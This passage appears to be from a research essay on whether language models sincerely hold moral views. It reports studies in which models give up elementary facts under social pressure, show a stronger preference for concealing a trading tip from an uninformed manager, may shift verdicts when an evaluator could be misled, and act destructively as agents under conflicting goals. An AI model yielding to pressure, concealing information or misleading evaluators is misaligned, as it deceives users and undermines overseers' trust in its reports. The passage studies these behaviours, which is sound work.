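A model that keeps its verdict when someone challenges it gives better evidence than one that answers once. But models sometimes give way even on elementary facts. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026 on five well-established facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Over several turns, they applied social pressure and general skepticism but gave no specific evidence against the facts. In some conversations, models reversed their position or suspended judgment. Some of the newer models held out longer.

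People tend to protect their most central beliefs even when they can't answer an objection. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the facts they tested were not central to the models in this way, but not that models lack beliefs. If a model can abandon 2 + 2 = 4 under pressure, abandoning a moral verdict under similar pressure is weak evidence that the verdict was insincere.

Some kinds of stability are also easy to produce. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, reversing the order of the answer options changed a model's verdict in 14.3 percent of ambiguous cases. Training in moral argument reduced this to 6.6 percent. Without training, putting four well-chosen examples in the prompt reduced it to 2.1 percent, and even arbitrary examples reduced it to 4.3 percent. A model can therefore become more consistent in this sense without acquiring a firmer moral view. Retelling a story from another point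 of view is a harder test, and many verdicts changed under it in the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva.

A sincere view should also change for good reasons. If the researcher adds that the teacher had allowed students to share answers, the model should stop condemning the student, and the internal reading should change too. If the user just repeats that everyone copies, neither the model's answer nor the reading should change much. A model that passes both parts of this test is responding to relevant reasons, not just repeating a fixed answer. The researcher should take the readings at the same stage of the model's reasoning each time, because Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs change as they deliberate.

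Researchers can also vary what the listener already knows. In Shkolnikov's trading story, when the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma 4 26B and 13 points stronger in Qwen 3.6 27B. The size of the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. In a moral version, researchers could tell the model that an evaluator has already seen how it judges similar acts. If this changes the verdict, the chance to mislead the evaluator may have influenced the original answer.

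### Later reasoning and conduct

If a model believes that copying is wrong, that belief should affect how it drafts exam rules, advises a teacher on grading or assesses a job applicant who once cheated, as well as how it answers "is copying wrong?" These tasks are most informative when the prompt doesn't ask for a moral judgment, because the model is then less likely to give a rehearsed one.

Conduct matters most on Hare's account, and what models do often differs from what they say. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on models that act in the world, concludes that the gap between moral judgment and behavior widens sharply once models work as autonomous agents. In stress tests, models that did well on tests of moral judgment sometimes acted destructively under conflicting goals or social pressure.

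A gap between the values a model endorses and those it shows in its decisions does not prove insincerity, because people have the same gap. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people and found that, in both groups, the values endorsed in a questionnaire only weakly matched those expressed in decisions about everyday scenarios.

One small experiment tested whether training a model to state moral views would also change what it agrees to do. The experimenter started with a 12-billion-parameter base model from the French company Mistral, so that earlier chatbot training would not supply ready-made refusals. The 6,000 training examples had three parts:

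- 45 percent were ordinary questions with helpful answers.
- 45 percent were questions about ethics and the world, answered from a Catholic point of view and without any refusals.
- 10 percent were refusals for reasons unrelated to morality, for example because the question was unclear.

The trained model refused roughly 80 percent of about 40 requests that conflicted with Catholic ethics, but only 8 percent of 40 unrelated requests. No training example had shown it refusing on moral grounds. A version trained without the nonmoral refusals refused only about 17 percent of the conflicting requests and deflected or partly answered another 17 percent.

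The model could have learned during pre-training what Catholics refuse to do, so the experimenter repeated the test with an invented religion. "Gramenism" venerates grasses and forbids monoculture, including bread made from a single grain. After training on about 12,000 examples, the model refused about 60 percent of the requests that broke the religion's rules. Some of its failures were misunderstandings. It once gave a recipe for single-grain bread, apparently mistaking the bread for a food the religion favored.

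This is encouraging evidence that moral statements can influence behavior the training never demonstrated. It fits Hare's idea that sincerely agreeing with a norm involves being ready to act on it. But the results are preliminary, and another model scored the refusals. The experimenter warns that refusals in widely used models may still be learned by rote. The model may also have learned to play a character who voices these views and refuses such requests.

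The drop from 80 to 17 percent is a reason to be careful when inferring a model's views from its conduct. Both versions learned to state Catholic views, but one had barely learned that it could refuse. So a model that helps with something it calls wrong may hold that view but have little practice in refusing. The experimenter took no internal readings, so we don't know whether the two versions evaluated the requests differently.
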